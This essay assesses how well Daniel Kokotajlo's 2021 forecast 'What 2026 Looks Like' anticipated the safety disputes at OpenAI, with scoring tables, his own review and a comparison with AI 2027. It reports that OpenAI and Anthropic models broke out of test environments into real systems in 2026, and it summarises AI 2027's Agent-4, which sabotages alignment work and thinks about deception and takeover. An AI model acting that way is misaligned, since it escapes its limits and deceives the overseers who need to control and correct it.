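Kokotajlo had the most influence on the Right to Warn letter, which he helped to organise, but others had grievances too. William Saunders, another signatory, had left OpenAI two months before him and told *The New York Times* that he had not signed up for an attitude of releasing things first and fixing them afterwards. The newspaper also reported that the departures of Sutskever and Leike had spurred other former employees to speak out. Some public protest was therefore likely in 2024 even without Kokotajlo, though this particular letter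 may not have been.

"What 2026 Looks Like" did not predict an open letter from AI researchers, so its author had no such prediction to fulfil. If it had, his role in the letter would be a serious reason to discount the prediction. The forecast may still have contributed to the letter indirectly, by helping him get a job at OpenAI, but that influence would not be evidence of foresight.

### Kokotajlo as a witness

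Kokotajlo is the source of the claim that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff left in 2024, and he helped make public the early test of GPT-4 in India. In April 2025, he and eleven other former employees offered a brief in Musk's lawsuit, as Fortune reported. The judge refused it because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions then before her.

Checking a forecast against events requires a record of those events that does not depend on the forecaster. Kokotajlo expected AGI soon and thought the companies building it were reckless. That outlook could have influenced both his forecast and his later description of OpenAI, where he worked, so using one to confirm the other risks circular reasoning.

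The simplest test is to leave out Kokotajlo's evidence. The case that the directors distrusted Altman rests on their sworn testimony and on Sutskever's memo. Anyone can read the exit agreements. Leike described the Superalignment team's difficulties himself, and about half a dozen people gave Kahn similar accounts. Without Kokotajlo's evidence we would lose the best estimate of how many safety researchers left, but the main conclusions about 2023 and 2024 would be the same.

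The India test also gives some idea of how reliable he is. He said he had been told that Microsoft lacked the safety board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed the test used GPT-4. Microsoft eventually withdrew its denial, so he had been right about something the company had disputed. One such case is encouraging but doesn't show that everything else he has said about OpenAI is accurate.

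Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, and he has campaigned for tighter regulation, so a bleak account of OpenAI suits his work. But it may hurt him financially, because he appears to have kept his OpenAI equity units. Todor Markov, who joined the same brief, told Fortune that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity.

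### How accurate was the forecast?

The most detailed published scoring is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a LessWrong post from February 2025. It rates everything in the forecast's entries for 2022, 2023 and 2024 that could reasonably count as a meaningful prediction.

| Rating | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
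| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions rated | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The post's total row lists 8 predictions as partly correct and 6 as wrong, which does not match its yearly figures. Either way, 19 of the 35 predictions (54%) were fully correct. That share falls from 78% in 2022 to 50% in 2023 and 44% in 2024, as expected of a story in which each year builds on the last.

Counting correct predictions rewards a forecaster for saying obvious things, so the post also rates difficulty. It uses a method that the research group Arb had developed to judge famous futurists. Each prediction gets a correctness score:

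- 0 if it was clearly wrong
- 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss
- 2 if it was clearly right

It also gets a difficulty score:

- 1 if people generally knew it already
- 2 if most experts expected it
- 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend
- 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed
- 5 if there was no trend to go on

Multiplying the two gives the post's "smartness" score, from 0 to 10. A correct statement of something everybody knew earns 2 points, and a correct prediction of something nobody had reason to expect earns 10. A wrong prediction earns 0, however bold it was.

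The post reports an average of 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness. The counts in its table would give about 1.34 for correctness, so some of the ratings or the arithmetic must have changed. For comparison, Arb's averages for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov were 0.82 and 2.50. But Asimov's predictions looked an average of 36 years ahead, while the ones scored here look less than three and a half years ahead. The post calls the comparison somewhat unfair.

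One of the predictions that most impressed the evaluator was that revenue in 2023 would be high enough to pay back the cost of training a model within about a year. The predictions that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 and that the chip shortage would ease seemed furthest off. Every prediction the evaluator marked clearly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo's mistakes came where he was speculating.

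These scores are only a rough guide, because one person did most of the rating in about an hour, largely by intuition, with an occasional web search. Eli Lifland looked at the first version and prompted some changes, but he did not check every prediction carefully or endorse all the scores. He was also not really an outsider, since he and Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* together less than six weeks later.

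Another rater might have scored the forecast quite differently. The evaluator also had an OpenAI model, o3-mini, score the predictions for 2022 and 2023, and its correctness ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model could not search the web, which probably explains part of the gap. People also disagree. The evaluator counted the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the forecast's most impressive. A year later, Collier reviewed the same prediction with Kokotajlo and judged that it had not quite come true, because companies did train some bigger models in 2024.

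The result also depends on which claims are scored. "The hype is building" counts as one prediction, and so does a figure for the computing power used in the largest training run. A forecaster can therefore score well by getting many small things right while missing something large.

The scores, though good on average for chatbots and computing power, are even less informative about disputes inside companies. The evaluator had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical predictions were generally more accurate than his predictions about society, and a quarrel between researchers and their managers is a social matter. The scoring also stops at 2024, while the forecast's only clash between staff and chief executives is in its 2026 entry.

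### His own review

Kokotajlo went through the forecast year by year in his 2026 interview with Collier for the magazine *Asterisk*. He thought reality had been closer to the story than he had expected. He was pleased with his predictions about AI assistants and the move from simple chatbots to systems that work through a task in many steps, though he said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

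He was also fairly hard on himself. He said he had "basically missed" on AI propaganda, which had spread less than he feared, and had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He had expected developers to make AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems. He had underestimated how popular chatbots would become, predicting hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026. He said he should not get the same credit for the feedback that occurs when users post strange chatbot conversations online and these end up in the training data of later models, because he had not predicted it.

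In the published interview, Kokotajlo doesn't claim to have foreseen Altman's dismissal, the end of the safety teams, the exit agreements or the letter. He could easily have done so, since he had lived through these events and Collier told her readers that his predictions were "frighteningly accurate". The interview was edited for length and mostly follows the text of the forecast, so his silence doesn't prove anything, but it suggests that he doesn't count the disputes among his successful predictions.

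Others who praise the forecast do not count the events at OpenAI among its successes either. Astral Codex Ten said "He got it all right", then immediately qualified this by listing some misses, including the propaganda. It mentions Kokotajlo's break with OpenAI as part of his biography. A co-author of *AI 2027* wrote the post, and that scenario's introduction says the 2021 forecast "aged remarkably well" and cites it as a reason to take the new one seriously. Both therefore had a motive to make the forecast's record look as good as possible, yet neither included the events at OpenAI in it.

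### Scoring a prediction he did not make

The evaluation's method can show how much credit a prediction of the disputes would have deserved. The scores below are illustrative, and Kokotajlo made only the last of the predictions scored.

| Prediction | In the forecast? | Correctness | Difficulty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and leaders at a leading lab clash over safety by 2024 | No | 2 | 2 or 3 | 4 to 6 |
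| A leading lab's board dismisses its chief executive by 2024, and the staff force his return | No | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| In 2026, some chief executives try to stop their AIs encouraging higher taxes or regulation, and many employees oppose them | Yes | 0 or 1 | 4 | 0 to 4 |

The prediction of a clash over safety would have been right but not very hard to make. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by early 2021, as Kokotajlo knew. Anyone who expected AI to become more powerful and profitable could have guessed that something similar would happen.

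One could argue for a slightly higher difficulty rating, because it was not clear in 2021 that safety had caused the split. The parting was friendly in public, and Amodei's earlier demands, as Sutskever described them, sound at least partly like a struggle for control. But a rating above 3 would be hard to justify, since a large group of researchers had just left OpenAI.

A 2021 prediction of a dismissal and a staff revolt would deserve the full 10 points, because nothing at the time pointed to it. People who credit Kokotajlo with foreseeing "the OpenAI drama" risk giving him those points for a general sense that AI companies would have internal tensions.

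The forecast gets no score for either prediction. A score of 0 would mean that Kokotajlo had said something false, but he said nothing on either subject. This is a weakness of any method that rates only what a forecaster wrote. Altman's dismissal was one of the biggest events in the AI industry in 2023, and leaving it out did not lower the forecast's score. But no story of a few thousand words could include everything, and it would be unfair to penalise this omission without also penalising every other forecast from 2021 that missed the event.

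The passage about taxes and regulation can be checked against events, and it has been mostly wrong so far. It was partly right that company leaders would try to shape their chatbots' politics. Collier and Kokotajlo discussed Elon Musk's company xAI, which had tried to move its chatbot Grok away from conventional liberal opinions, with limited success in Collier's view. But that effort was about politics in general and had little to do with taxes. There is no well-known case of employees fighting a chief executive over what a chatbot may say about taxes, although 2026 has a few weeks left.

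Kokotajlo told Collier that technology companies had not stayed as openly left-wing as he had expected. Some have since supported Donald Trump, and others have tried to look neutral. He also pointed out that nobody had blown the whistle on a company for secretly training its chatbot to shift users' opinions. A generous rater might give the passage 1 for correctness. Its details make it difficult, so it would earn 4 points at most, which is less than the best score for the vaguer prediction that he did not make.

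### The causes he imagined

A forecast deserves more credit when events happen for the reasons it gives. Someone who predicts that a flood will close a bridge has not shown much understanding if a strike closes it instead.

In *What 2026 looks like*, anything that might alarm people about safety comes from how AI systems behave in staged tests. The disputes at OpenAI were about candour, review procedures, computing power and contracts, and could have happened in much the same way even if no AI had ever behaved strangely in a test.

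Kokotajlo deserves some credit for predicting one condition behind the disputes, a commercial boom in 2023. The boom helps to explain why product teams and safety researchers at OpenAI were competing for the same chips, and why Leike complained about "shiny products". But Kokotajlo did not predict that the boom would lead to this conflict. In his story, the money leads to more start-ups and more apps, most of which don't work yet.

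### Disputes at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Safety researchers have kept resigning publicly since 2024, and not only from OpenAI. In *AI safety shake-up*, Barrett (2026) reported in February that several researchers had quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week, warning of risks.

The most prominent case came that September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. In posts on X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

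Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that, unlike with earlier resignations, important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the researcher who resigned. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Straits Times reported in *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) that Anthropic had also removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks.

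This dispute came much closer to being about danger than those of 2023 and 2024. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their testing while they added safeguards. Coxon mainly objected to the race between the companies, so the break-ins may not have been why he left. But they gave people who shared his fears concrete incidents to cite, which OpenAI's critics had mostly lacked in 2024.

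In his forecast, Kokotajlo imagined that people would dismiss alarming AI behaviour because researchers could stage a test to show almost anything. A break-in at another company's servers is harder to dismiss. His prediction was about staged tests in 2025, so the events of 2026 do not strictly contradict it. But they show that AI behaviour could contribute to an internal dispute once it had consequences outside the laboratory, which the published forecast does not include.

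The two sides were also harder to tell apart in 2026, as critics and managers increasingly agreed about the danger and argued about who should slow down first. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that chief executives of leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown.

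There is no sign that Kokotajlo had a direct part in Coxon's resignation. Coxon resigned from a company founded by former OpenAI employees, so such conflicts do not depend on Altman's character or on one company's contracts. But if they arise this easily, predicting them in general terms in 2021 would have been less remarkable than it looks from OpenAI's history alone.

### Internal conflict in *AI 2027*

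*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, contains what the 2021 forecast leaves out. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI system, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any person. In September 2027 the company finds signs that Agent-4 is working against it. Copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to them, almost as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Tools for examining its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to.

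The safety team circulates a memo and, in a series of tense meetings, argues for shelving Agent-4 until the team understands what is going on. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but unconvinced. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to *The New York Times*. Congress demands testimony, and the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after intense employee protests. A joint committee of officials and company leaders hears the researchers' case. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that lets the company continue at almost full speed. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, and the worried researchers can do little except hope they were wrong.

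Much of this resembles what had happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 nearly all of the company's employees had protected its chief executive from the people trying to remove him. Kokotajlo had taken his concerns to *The New York Times* in June 2024. A note in the scenario defines OpenBrain's alignment team as whoever is working on the problems that OpenAI's Superalignment team was trying to solve. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the people at OpenBrain, who can barely follow what their AIs are doing, with its board of directors, who can barely follow what the company is doing. The events of 2023 probably influenced that comparison.

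Kokotajlo had lived through a conflict of this kind by the time of *AI 2027*, and the scenario's own summary, which Manuel reposted, lists experience at OpenAI among its sources. That is the obvious explanation for the difference between the two stories, but other things had changed too. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 forecast alone and *AI 2027* with four co-authors. *AI 2027* is mostly about one company, which leaves more room for office politics. It also describes far more capable AI, and a safety team has more to fight about when a system may be plotting against it. Kokotajlo's lost chapter on 2027 might have included such conflicts as well.

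*AI 2027* does not make the earlier forecast more credible, because the staff revolt, the whistleblowing and the coverage in *The New York Times* had already happened when it was published in April 2025. Predicting that something similar would happen again would rate about 3 for difficulty on the evaluation's scale, because it followed a trend. The cause is more original, since OpenBrain's dispute begins with evidence that an AI is deceiving its developers. The scenario sets that dispute in the autumn of 2027, so nobody can score it yet.

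Kokotajlo's influence will be a bigger problem for judging *AI 2027* than it is for the 2021 forecast. He told Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that *AI 2027* was written partly to "wake up the world". About a million people visited its web page in the first few weeks, and many of them presumably work in AI. Its authors have denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the events they describe will not happen. But an employee who leaks a safety memo in 2027 may well have read the scenario first, and a chief executive who agrees to shelve a suspicious model may have read it too. If either of them took it seriously, their actions could make the forecast more or less accurate.
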